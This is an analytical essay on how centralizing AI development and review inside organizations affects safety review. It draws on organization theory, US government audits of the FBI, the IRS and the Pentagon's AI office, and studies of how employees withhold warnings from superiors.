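# Does centralizing AI development inside large organizations strengthen or weaken safety review?

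## What is being centralized, and how safety review can fail

Safety review is the examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's risks by people who can approve, change, delay or refuse its development or use. A hospital group that wants software to sort its X-rays needs someone to ask what happens when the software misses a tumour, and a company that trains large language models needs someone to ask what harm strangers could do with them. As AI systems have multiplied, large organizations have had to decide where to place these reviewers and whether one unit or many should build the AI. Some have merged scattered teams into a single laboratory or office, others have split up central teams, and a few have done both within a couple of years.

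Whether centralizing AI development strengthens safety review has no simple answer, mainly because "centralizing" covers several decisions that an organization can make separately. A company can put all its model-builders in one laboratory and leave review to the product divisions, or it can let many departments build what they like and send everything through one committee. Each choice tends to fix one weakness and create another. A single review office may know about every system but have nobody free to examine them. A reviewer who sits beside the engineers may hear of a problem the same afternoon, but may also depend for promotion on someone who wants to release the product.

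### Four things an organization can centralize

Most discussion of centralizing AI is about centralized development, in which one unit builds an organization's main AI systems. Centralized review is a separate matter, in which one body examines AI systems from the whole organization, regardless of who built them. Many organizations settle on a federated arrangement, in which a central body sets the rules and separate units carry them out.

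Stop authority is the power to block a release or use, rather than only advise against it. It can be centralized separately from the reviewers. An organization can have a central committee of experts that only advises, leaving every decision with the divisions, or it can spread reviewers across a dozen departments while the chief executive makes every final decision.

Finally, reviewers report to somebody. The reporting line is the chain of superiors between a reviewer and the person who makes the final decision. An embedded reviewer works inside the unit that builds the system and usually reports to its head. An independent reviewer has a budget, pay and a reporting line that do not depend on the unit under review. People often treat "central" and "independent" as synonyms, but they come apart easily. An imaginary insurance company could combine the position of its builders and the position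 of its reviewers in four ways:

| | Embedded reviewers | Independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **One unit builds** | One laboratory builds every model. The testers work in the laboratory, and its director sets their pay. | One laboratory builds every model. The testers belong to the chief risk officer's department, which has its own budget. |
| **Many units build** | The motor, home and health divisions each build their own models. Each employs a reviewer who answers to the division's head. | The three divisions build their own models. A review office outside all of them examines each one. |

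With one laboratory and embedded testers, the insurer has centralized review about as far as it can, since a single team examines everything the company builds, but nobody outside the laboratory reviews anything. If the company then moved to three divisions and an outside review office, it would decentralize development and make review more independent at the same time, and anyone who later counted its accidents could not tell which change had caused any difference. The table also omits stop authority, so reviewers in any of the four cells might be able to block a launch or might only be able to write a memo about it.

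Some evidence supports putting reviewers close to the work. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with six German officials at six agencies. Those who had worked in mixed teams, with governance staff inside the project, reported more successful projects and smoother governance. Six interviews is a very small sample, and smoother governance is not necessarily safer, because a review that never finds problems also runs smoothly.

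### The path of a risk finding

Suppose the insurer is nine days from launching an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. A tester discovers that wording a question in a certain way can make the assistant read out somebody else's medical details, which happens in three out of two hundred attempts.

The finding exists only because somebody tested the assistant. If the health division had bought it ready-made, or had not thought of it as AI, nobody would have tested it.

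The tester now has to write the problem up, and "three in two hundred" may become "rare". Without a form to fill in or a named person to send it to, the tester may just mention it in a chat channel and go back to work. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people in 19 organizations, most of them in the United States, who worked on what the industry calls responsible AI: fairness, accountability and related harms. Eleven of the 26 did this work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One described running into the question "Whose job is this?" When that is unclear, a finding can be lost without anyone deciding to drop it. The interviews date from late 2019, when few companies had formal roles of this kind, so the proportions are out of date, but the question of ownership remains.

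Next, a manager weighs the finding against the launch. The manager can order a fix, accept the risk, or escalate the unresolved concern to a higher level. Settling it without escalation may be justified, but incentives can also influence the decision. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, summarizes a critique of risk management in finance, where risk-takers had incentives to put profit ahead of caution. An embedded reviewer is most exposed to pressure at this step because the manager may also be the reviewer's boss.

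If the manager does escalate, the case goes to a committee. Many organizations now have an AI governance board, a standing committee that sets AI rules or decides on disputed uses. Its members will probably see a summary written by the division, perhaps one line among forty. Schuett repeats an observation from research on banks that risk staff may not realize they see only what the business chooses to show them, and the same applies to these boards. Economists have formal models of how extra approval steps trade one kind of error for another, but even a well-designed review can fail because the board doesn't meet until after the launch.

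Someone with the authority to stop the launch then either acts on the finding or does not. If the board can only advise, it must pass the finding to someone such as the chief operating officer, who may launch anyway. This differs from the earlier losses because the finding reached the decision-maker, and an identifiable person took responsibility for the choice. Better review cannot rule out such bad decisions, but it makes it harder for the people who made them to deny responsibility later.

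Attendees at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine learning conference recommended giving people at several levels the ability to veto and building communication channels between levels. Both recommendations apply to this path. If people lower down can veto, a finding has to pass through fewer levels before someone can act on it. The attendees were a self-selected group who already cared about the subject, and nobody has tested their advice against an alternative.

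### Bottlenecks, rubber stamps and unseen risks

Review fails in three main ways, and each leaves different traces.

A bottleneck is a review step that receives more cases than it can handle, so that work waits or goes around it. The signs are long waits, a growing queue, vacant reviewer posts and meetings that do not take place. For example, the AI Ethics Council at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) votes on proposed AI uses once they move beyond research into planning. The Department of Justice inspector general's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the council approved 20 uses between January 2022 and July 2024, after an average of 40 days. Another 17 were still pending at the end of that period, after waiting an average of 173 days and, in one case, 302.

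The two averages are not quite comparable, because the shorter one counts only cases that got through. FBI staff told the auditors that they had paused reviews in 2024, except for urgent cases, because new federal guidance was changing the rules, so the queue does not prove that a central council is inherently slow. But the pause does show a risk of having only one council, because ordinary approvals stopped across the whole bureau.

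A rubber stamp is a review that approves nearly everything without affecting what the organization builds or releases. A refusal rate close to zero is weak evidence of one on its own. The FBI figures count submissions and approvals, and twenty approvals could come from a council that approves everything or from one whose questions make teams repair or withdraw weak proposals before the vote. Under the bureau's rules, a team that cannot show compliance must revise its plan or retire the project. Telling the two kinds of council apart requires knowing what changed because of review, such as conditions attached, features removed or launches postponed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can survive in name while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to make it count. Their perspective piece contains no new measurements,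 but it suggests sensible things to check, such as how many hours a reviewer has per case and whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome.

The remaining failure is a risk that no reviewer ever sees. It leaves no review queue or meeting minutes, so the best available signs are gaps in the organization's own inventory of its AI systems: missing systems, systems added years late, and entries with blank fields. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Eleven of them had taken one to two years or longer to be added. A system for spotting possible insider threats, begun in November 2022, was not added until June 2025. Several tools that help build criminal cases were missing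 from the inventory.

Some of these gaps came from purchases. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI. FBI staff told Department of Justice auditors that vendors may build AI into products without disclosing it, so that employees use it unknowingly and without review. Centralizing development does not address this problem, because the AI was developed outside the organization.

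Gaps in AI inventories are common in government. An earlier GAO review found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of 20 agencies for fiscal 2022. But these gaps are only a proxy for danger. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, as MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports. When it did produce one, it listed seven projects, all in early development, so very little may have gone unreported.

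A single cause can lead to several kinds of failure. After staff cuts at the IRS in 2025, the central AI governance team stopped checking the quality of inventory entries and accepted partial ones, some with little more than a name and a contact. Officials preferred a partial entry to none, which is reasonable for an understaffed team. But the shortage of reviewers, which typically causes bottlenecks, also left the team knowing less about the AI it oversees.

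### The three-lines model

Banks, airlines and many other large organizations divide responsibility for risk in a standard way, called the three-lines model. The people who build a product manage its risks. A risk function, which may include risk managers, compliance staff and security specialists, supports and challenges them. Internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board of directors.

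Directors meet a few times a year and depend on executives for most of what they know, so they need a source of information that executives do not control. *The Three Lines Model*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors, gives this role to internal audit. To be independent, internal audit must be accountable to the board, have unrestricted access to people, resources and data, and be free from interference in its work. A chief risk officer can gain some independence by reporting to the board, but remains part of management. Once risk staff set policies and limits, someone else has to review their work.

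When the institute revised the model in July 2020, it stressed that the lines are roles and not an organization chart. One person can have both building and risk-checking duties. The model therefore fits any of the insurer's four arrangements, provided that internal audit is outside management, and it includes no recommendation on whether to centralize. It also would not necessarily help with the leaking assistant, because nine days is too short for most audits. Months afterwards, an auditor could discover that findings of that kind never get past the division's managers.

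Schuett reports critics' objections that risk staff are too close to the people making money and often lack the expertise to challenge them, and that extra layers take time. Critics also say the model can create a false sense of security because, in a line he quotes from two banking scholars, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He thinks the model withstands these objections if a company implements it well. He was also among the early proponents of internal audit for AI companies.

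By 2025 few of those companies had put anything like this in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and none described a full central function to coordinate AI risk management. Ten earned at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but it was often unclear from the wording who made the final decision or could veto it.

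### What counts as evidence

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of whole organizations on this question, and probably nobody will. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three-lines model reduces risk, even though 75 percent of respondents in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors said their organizations followed it. Researchers cannot assign companies at random to different structures, and no two companies implement the model alike. The closest evidence he found was a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany. In it, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but perceived risk is a weak measure of actual risk.

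The remaining sources have different limits. Government auditors can read internal records and question officials, so they are the best source on waiting times and missing systems, but they mostly test compliance with rules. Accident investigators can trace a single warning from person to person, but they study only organizations where something went wrong, so their findings reveal little about similar organizations that had no accident. Much of what outsiders know about informal practice inside private companies comes from press reports, often based on accounts from people who left unhappy. Surveys and interviews record how review feels to the people who do it.

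Even before-and-after cases that look clean tend to be hard to interpret. In 2024 the IRS required business units to send their AI uses through a centralized review. In March 2025 it suspended those reviews and left oversight to each unit, and in February 2026 it brought back an independent check by internal experts for high-impact uses. GAO audited skills, inventories and investment management but did not count hazards that reviews missed, so its audit doesn't show whether more risks were missed during the suspension. Staff cuts and a change in federal guidance in the same period would also make any increase hard to attribute to the suspension.

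Company documents need the most caution because a published structure describes only what should happen. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may underrate a company that has strong practices but documents little, and overrate one that writes well but doesn't follow through. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish those results.

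## What organization theory predicts

Without controlled comparisons, simple models can still show what effect a change in structure should have. The models below leave out almost everything about a real company, which makes it easy to see which assumption produces which result and to ask whether that assumption holds in a particular organization.

### Two reviewers and two kinds of error

A review can go wrong by approving an unsafe system or by blocking a safe one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how an organization's structure affects how often fallible reviewers make each mistake. Sah and Stiglitz built the model to compare central planning with free markets, but it applies to any approval process.

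Suppose a reviewer approves 90 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 81 percent of safe systems (0.9 × 0.9) and 4 percent of unsafe ones (0.2 × 0.2) get through. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. If either approval is enough, a system is stopped only when both reviewers reject it, so 99 percent of safe systems and 36 percent of unsafe ones get through. They call this a polyarchy. An organization can create a polyarchy by accident if it lets product teams choose their reviewer and try another after a refusal.

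| Approval rule | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 99% | 36% |
| Both must approve, but the second copies the first | 90% | 20% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 97% | 10% |

When the second reviewer always copies the first, the figures are the same as for one reviewer, and the organization pays for a review that adds nothing. Real reviewers usually fall somewhere between copying and judging independently. If the second reviewer copies in half of all cases and judges afresh in the other half, 12 percent of unsafe systems get through. Even diligent reviewers can repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. At the imaginary insurer whose claims assistant leaks medical details, a committee that reads only the division's own summary will tend to miss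 whatever the division missed.

Whether a second approval is worth requiring depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 100 systems, 80 safe and 20 unsafe, requiring it blocks about seven more safe systems and three more unsafe ones. Leaving aside the time and money spent on the review itself, the requirement is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe system does more than 2.25 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. A tool that suggests meeting times might not meet that threshold, but a system that reads out strangers' medical records surely would.

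A three-person board that decides by majority makes fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections than a single reviewer, but it needs three times as many reviews. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out the best committee size and how much agreement to require by weighing the gains from more thorough evaluation against its cost.

All these figures hold only if reviewers are equally good, make independent errors and behave the same way under every rule. The last condition is doubtful. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) models an expert who leans towards approval and responds to the rules. When the project also needs somebody else's vote, the expert can be less cautious, because an approval only counts if the other person agrees. If two reviewers each relaxed until they passed 45 percent of unsafe systems, the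 pair would pass 20 percent, the same as one careful reviewer alone.

### A test on mutual funds

Few organizations know how the projects they rejected would have turned out, which makes the model hard to test. Mutual funds are an exception, since a stock the managers rejected still has a price. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) analysed 153,457 purchases by 609 funds over ten quarters, from late 2004 to early 2007. He classified the funds by how the research firm Morningstar described their management. In 324 funds, one person chose the stocks. In 233 "centralized" funds, several managers had to agree on each purchase, and in 52 "decentralized" funds, several managers each picked stocks alone. To measure errors, he compared each fund's choices with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from stocks the fund had recently held.

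The decentralized funds bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter and the centralized ones 15.9. As the model predicts, the decentralized funds missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones. Funds with a single manager fell in between on both errors, but their difference from the centralized funds was not statistically reliable.

When Csaszar added the two kinds of error together, however, the total was about the same for all three structures, because requiring agreement reduced one kind and increased the other. The effects were also small. Structure and his control variables together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in either error. Structure had no detectable effect on decisions to sell, which fund managers told him were semi-automatic. A safety sign-off that follows a preset rule might likewise have the same result whoever gives it.

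The funds chose their own structures, so other differences between them could have contributed to the results. Missing a dollar of gain also hurts a fund as much as losing a dollar, whereas in safety the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Csaszar recommends requiring agreement where wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections, and gives the example of an IT department trying not to leak sensitive information.

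He uses "centralized" to mean that several people must agree, but a central review office in the sense used here could require one approval or five. Another comparison of funds, *Organizational Diseconomies in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that centralized funds did better with companies that investors assess from hard information, such as published figures. Decentralized funds did better with those assessed from soft information, meaning impressions that are hard to write down. If AI review is similar, a distant central office should judge test scores well, but be less able to judge a tester's feeling that the assistant is behaving oddly.

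### Waiting for a decision

Every additional approval takes somebody's time. In the simplest queue model, one office handles cases in order, and both the arrivals and the time each case needs vary at random. The average time from submission to decision is then 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). An office that can complete 10 reviews a week and receives 8 takes half a week on average. If it receives 9.5, the average rises to two weeks, and at 9.9 to ten weeks. If it receives 10 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

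So an office can keep up with its reviews for a long time and then become a bottleneck after a modest rise in submissions. A stricter approval rule can have the same effect. If the office receiving 8 systems a week must review each one twice, it needs to complete 16 reviews a week but has capacity for only 10, so its backlog keeps growing.

The same formula also supports centralized review. If two divisional offices can each complete 5 reviews a week and each receive 4, a case takes a week on average. Merging them into one team with a capacity of 10 and 8 arrivals cuts the average to half a week, because reviewers no longer sit idle in one division while cases pile up in the other. This works only if every reviewer can handle every case. If people who know motor insurance are slow with medical claims, and the merged team loses 10 percent of its capacity, the average returns to a week.

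The formula also assumes that nobody leaves the queue and that reviewers take the same care however long it gets. In practice, a product team may launch without approval or describe its system in a way that avoids review, and reviewers may skim. An office that spends less time on each case can clear its backlog and report short waiting times while approving far more than 20 percent of unsafe systems. Waiting times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many hours reviewers spend on each case.

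### Warnings on the way up

Warnings can be lost as well as delayed. If warnings go through three managers in turn and each passes on 80 percent of those they receive, about 51 percent reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 64 percent with two managers.

The hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz describe for products also applies to warnings. Requiring three managers to agree to a release makes an organization more cautious, but requiring the same agreement before a warning reaches the chief executive makes it less cautious, because fewer warnings get through. An organization that adds a layer of management to both processes may become stricter about the risks it hears of but hear of fewer.

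Warnings are much more likely to arrive if they have a second route. If the insurer's tester can also write directly to an executive, and such messages get through 80 percent of the time, about 90 percent of warnings arrive by at least one route. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, has argued for giving safety staff their own reporting line to top management.

The calculation assumes that managers decide independently and that each warning either arrives intact or is lost. It would count a report of "three in two hundred" as delivered even if it arrived as "rare." It also leaves out false alarms. Managers help by dropping these, because an executive who received every one would soon have a backlog of warnings to review.

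A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes somebody has already sent a warning. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that strong forces in many organizations lead employees to withhold information about potential problems, and that this silence is collective, since people develop a shared belief about what is safe or worthwhile to say. In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

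For more detail on why people keep quiet, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees who were studying part-time for business degrees. Thirty-four of them had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it important. Among the reasons they gave:

- 30 percent of the 40 feared a negative label such as "troublemaker";
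- 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship;
- 25 percent thought speaking up would make no difference;
- 22.5 percent feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion.

The sample is small, and most of the issues had little to do with safety. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss. The interviewers also asked whether people had ever kept silent, so 34 out of 40 does not measure how often a given warning goes unsent and should not be used in the 80 percent calculation. The reasons people gave for keeping silent are more useful. An independent reporting line protects a reviewer from punishment by the head of the unit under review, but a reviewer whose salary is protected can still think that complaining is pointless or dread being known as difficult. Those worries depend more on what happened to the last person who spoke up than on the reporting line.

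Twenty-six of the 34 indicated that colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," one said. Spreading reviewers around may therefore do less to prevent silence than it would if each decided independently. If five people know of a hazard and each has an independent 50 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. If they take their cue from each other, that chance could be close to 50 percent.

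### Advice from someone who wants to launch

Besides approving honestly, copying somebody or saying nothing, an embedded reviewer may slant the advice toward release, because the reviewer shares some of the team's desire to release the system. But the reviewer also knows the system better than the executive does, so the executive has to choose whether to take the advice and decide or let the reviewer decide.

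Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a superior should delegate decisions to a subordinate unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the superior's uncertainty. This is surprising because most people's instinct is to take decisions away from someone who is biased.

To see why, suppose the claims assistant needs between 100 and 200 more hours of testing, with every figure equally likely. The reviewer knows the right number but prefers 10 hours fewer than the executive would. If the reviewer decides, the assistant always gets 10 hours too few.

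Now suppose the reviewer only advises. The executive knows about the bias and adds 10 hours to whatever the reviewer recommends. The reviewer expects that and recommends even less, so precise numbers stop being believable. The most informative report that remains believable is whether the need is below or above 170 hours, and the executive orders 135 or 185 accordingly. At exactly 170, the reviewer would like 160, which is equally far from both, so the reviewer gains nothing by lying. But the executive now misses the right figure by about 18 hours (the root-mean-square error, which suits a model that penalizes large misses heavily). The decision is no longer biased, but the lost information causes a larger error than the 10-hour bias did.

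With a bias of 30 hours, the executive can't believe any report and so orders 150 hours every time. This misses by about 29 hours, slightly less than the 30-hour miss under delegation. Delegation is better only when the bias is below about 29 hours.

This suggests letting embedded reviewers decide the questions on which they know much more than their superiors and want nearly the same thing. That probably includes how to test a system, but probably not whether to postpone a launch on which the whole team's bonuses depend. Dessein also found that superiors sometimes do best to hand control to an intermediary. A review office might fill that role if its head understands the engineers but doesn't fully share their eagerness to launch.

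Dessein's result has three limits. First, testing hours can vary by degrees, but a release is often a yes-or-no decision. For yes-or-no decisions, Garfagnini and colleagues found that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the superior has no information of her own and the subordinate's bias is small. When the bias is large, she should not delegate. If she has information of her own, taking advice is better than delegating or requiring both parties to approve. Second, Dessein assumes that ten hours too much testing is as bad as ten too little, which understates the case for control where one bad release could be catastrophic. Third, he assumes the superior knows how biased the subordinate is. When the conflict appears only in some situations, and only the subordinate knows which, advice can be more informative than his main result implies.

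Alonso (2009) found that when two decisions complement each other, giving a subordinate control of one can make the subordinate more honest about the other. For instance, the insurer might let the health division choose how to repair the assistant but keep the launch decision for itself. If the decisions are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

### Laboratory tests of upward communication

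Experiments have supported part of this theory. In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) had people play superiors and informed subordinates for money. When the theory predicted that superiors would keep authority, they almost always did, and subordinates told the truth. But many superiors also kept authority when the theory predicted they would delegate.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, varied how often a manager's and a worker's interests clashed. The manager had to choose among three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite gave her 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's favourite gave the reverse, and a compromise gave each 80. The manager could take the worker's advice,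 or delegate the choice and rule out some of the projects.

Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched their managers' and distorted it when they clashed. For a company with embedded reviewers, a long record of accurate reports on routine systems would therefore be poor evidence that a report threatening a major launch is accurate. Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when a clash was more likely, much as a company might let divisions approve low-risk systems and send the rest to a central board. But managers did not choose between delegating and taking advice as the theory predicted, and often kept authority regardless.

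The form of communication may matter as much as who decides. *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2025) describes an experiment in which two agents knew the circumstances, their manager did not, and each agent had reasons to mislead her. Agents who could send only preset messages often lied. When the manager made the decision and everyone could chat freely, agents hardly ever lied, and the groups captured about half of the possible gains from using the agents' information. Adding features of chat to the preset messages had less than half the effect on lying that free chat had. Brandts and Cooper do not know why conversation works so well, but they suspect that existing theories underrate centralization because those theories predict too much lying.

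This would favour a central safety review board that talks to testers over one that reads forms. However, the players in the experiment could not lose their jobs, and a manager knew exactly whom to ask and what to ask about, whereas the executive at the insurer may not know there is a leak to discuss.

### Predictions for real organizations

The histories of the Pentagon's AI office and the large AI companies, along with the older accidents at NASA and BP, can provide evidence for or against several of these predictions.

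| Change in the organization | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It requires another independent approval | More refusals, conditions and delays, and fewer unsafe releases | Reviewers who judge independently but never change an outcome |
| Product teams can choose their reviewer | More unsafe systems get through | Teams choose freely and the strictest reviewers stay busy |
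| Submissions grow faster than review staff | Long waits, cases that bypass review or less time per case | The same staff handle many more cases just as thoroughly and quickly |
| Reviewers move further from the final decision-maker | Fewer warnings reach the top | Executives hear of as many problems, just as early |
| Reviewers move into the building team | Better knowledge of routine problems, but softer advice when a major launch is at stake | Embedded reviewers repeatedly delay valuable launches |
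| Reviewers gain independence, but earlier warnings changed nothing | Silence continues | Reports increase although nobody has acted on earlier ones |

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralized system, because so much depends on who appoints them. A change of leadership should therefore affect a central review office more than a scattered group of reviewers. The quality of its reviews should also vary more over time, so a single good or bad year would be weak evidence about the structure itself.

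The theory on stop authority is unsettled. Dessein found that a superior who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. But Garfagnini and colleagues cite a model by Marino in which a veto can be better than full delegation even when the subordinate's bias is small, because it deters some of the worst proposals. If vetoes work by deterrence, a board that almost never refuses anything may still influence which projects are proposed.

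## The Pentagon's central AI office, from JAIC to CDAO and after

The US Department of Defense has had a central AI office since 2018. The office has had three names and has reported to three different officials. Government auditors published detailed reports on it in 2024 and 2026, so outsiders can compare the office before and after a change in its reporting line, although much else changed at the same time.

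The Department of Defense has never centralized its AI development. The Army, Navy, Air Force and the department's other components develop and buy their own systems. The central office runs some shared systems, writes policy and gives advice. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, so both names appear in its documents.

### Three names and three superiors

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, began in June 2018 under the Chief Information Officer, who runs the department's information technology. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the founding memo gave JAIC oversight of almost all AI work in the services and agencies, but left any project under $15 million to the service or agency running it. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI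 Officer (CDAO)* (2025) says that JAIC's role in projects above $15 million a year was to coordinate them. A coordinator learns of a project and can fit it together with others, but cannot stop it. The threshold also sorted projects by cost, which is a poor guide to danger because software that picks out targets can be cheap.

JAIC ran some projects itself, including work on disaster relief and on predicting when equipment would need repair. By late 2020 it was turning towards helping the services use AI to solve their own problems, but it still had no authority to buy systems, as C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020) reported. The defense act for fiscal 2021 allowed JAIC's director to spend up to $75 million on developing, buying and maintaining AI. It also made the office report to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official,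 instead of the Chief Information Officer.

In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and the team behind the Advana data platform to merge into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The office started work in February 2022 and reported to the deputy secretary. Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" office. The Chief Data Officer worked with the CDAO but still formally reported through the Chief Information Officer, as a 2019 law required.

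On August 14, 2025, Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg's memo described the move as a way to unite AI strategy, development and use under one official, deliver systems faster, and settle who would look after and pay for shared platforms. In January 2026, another memo made Michael the department's only chief technology officer and abolished three older steering bodies, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains. He now oversees the CDAO, the research agency DARPA and the center that manages the department's testing resources.

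On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, its third name. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Existing programs and partnerships continue under the new name, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

| Date and name | Superior | Mandate | Power over other units |
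|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, JAIC | Chief Information Officer | Speed up the use of AI, set common standards, run some joint projects | Coordinates projects above $15 million a year |
| January 2021, JAIC | Deputy secretary | The same, with more help for the services | The same, plus money to develop and buy AI |
| February 2022, CDAO | Deputy secretary | Strategy, policy and services for data and AI | Writes policy and guidance that components carry out |
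| August 2025, CDAO | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | The same legal duties, with more emphasis on fast delivery | The same; from January 2026, can also order components to release data |
| November 2026, Super Intelligence Office | No change announced | Put "super intelligence" tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale" | No change announced |

Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name did not change any regulation. But the office did become less transparent. Its redesigned website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andrew Mapes, while earlier versions listed more officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the software commanders use to combine intelligence and follow a battle. An anonymous source told Vincent that the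 program's director had left and suggested that several other senior jobs were vacant. People outside the office who have a concern about Maven no longer have a published name to send it to.

### Responsible AI as a federated arrangement

The department calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". In February 2020 it adopted five principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A May 2021 memo added six priority areas, including governance. The June 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", such as building tools and setting up review processes, and assigned each to a particular organization.

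GAO published an audit of this work on October 14, 2026. CDAO officials described the approach to the auditors as federated. The CDAO writes the guidance and policies, and the components carry them out with staff and money they must find themselves. One of the first lines of effort finished was for each component to appoint or hire a Responsible AI lead. Working-level staff from different components are supposed to meet through the Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from May 2021.

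GAO lists the CDAO's duties as leading, guiding, overseeing policy and providing services such as training, but not blocking a component's system. The CDAO's toolkit for identifying and tracking risks in AI projects is also voluntary. The CDAO therefore has little authority to stop the services' AI systems, and its influence depends on whether the services want its advice. For example, if an Air Force tester finds that a target-recognition program mistakes one kind of truck for another in snow, the CDAO can supply test methods and the council can tell the Army, which may be about to buy something similar, but the Air Force decides what to do about the problem.

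Officials told GAO that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also removing policy barriers. The 2022 plan makes a reasonable argument for combining assessment with promoting adoption, which is that commanders who trust a system will use it sooner. But the two goals conflict when a system tests badly and the division should advise waiting.

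The division's independence also depends on whose system it is examining. It is outside the Air Force, so its staff can criticize an Air Force program without risking their pay or promotion. But the CDAO also runs large programs, including Maven. When the division's staff examine one of those, they are embedded reviewers working for an office whose leaders want the program to succeed.

### Unclear authority after the merger

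The first of the two reports on the office is *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024), by the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. The evaluation ran from January 2023 to June 2024, when the CDAO held its highest position in the hierarchy.

The evaluators found that the CDAO's charter was still a draft two years after it was due. Hicks had ordered the charter by June 1, 2022, to set out the office's functions, authorities and relations with other offices. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of consultation the charter needed across the department and a shortage of staff in the administrative office that publishes policy. An official from that office told the evaluators that the charter was "key" because with it "everyone will understand the rules of the road."

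The evaluators also identified more than 60 legal and policy documents that still named one of the four merged organizations as owner. The draft charter and its companion instruction would have absorbed or cancelled six of them.

Meanwhile, the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer disagreed about who was responsible for what. Hicks's memo had made the CDAO responsible for creating "digital infrastructure", but the Chief Information Officer was already responsible for information systems. The two offices disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered, and both worried that their duties overlapped. They settled some matters, and in March 2024 the Chief Information Officer handed over two data-sharing policies that both thought belonged with the CDAO.

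A tester who sees a fault in a shared AI platform may therefore not know which of the two offices should fix it. However, the DoD Inspector General reported no such case. The evaluators studied strategy and policy documents and postponed a planned review of how the CDAO develops and buys AI. They concluded only that the department "may not" be getting the full benefits of AI.

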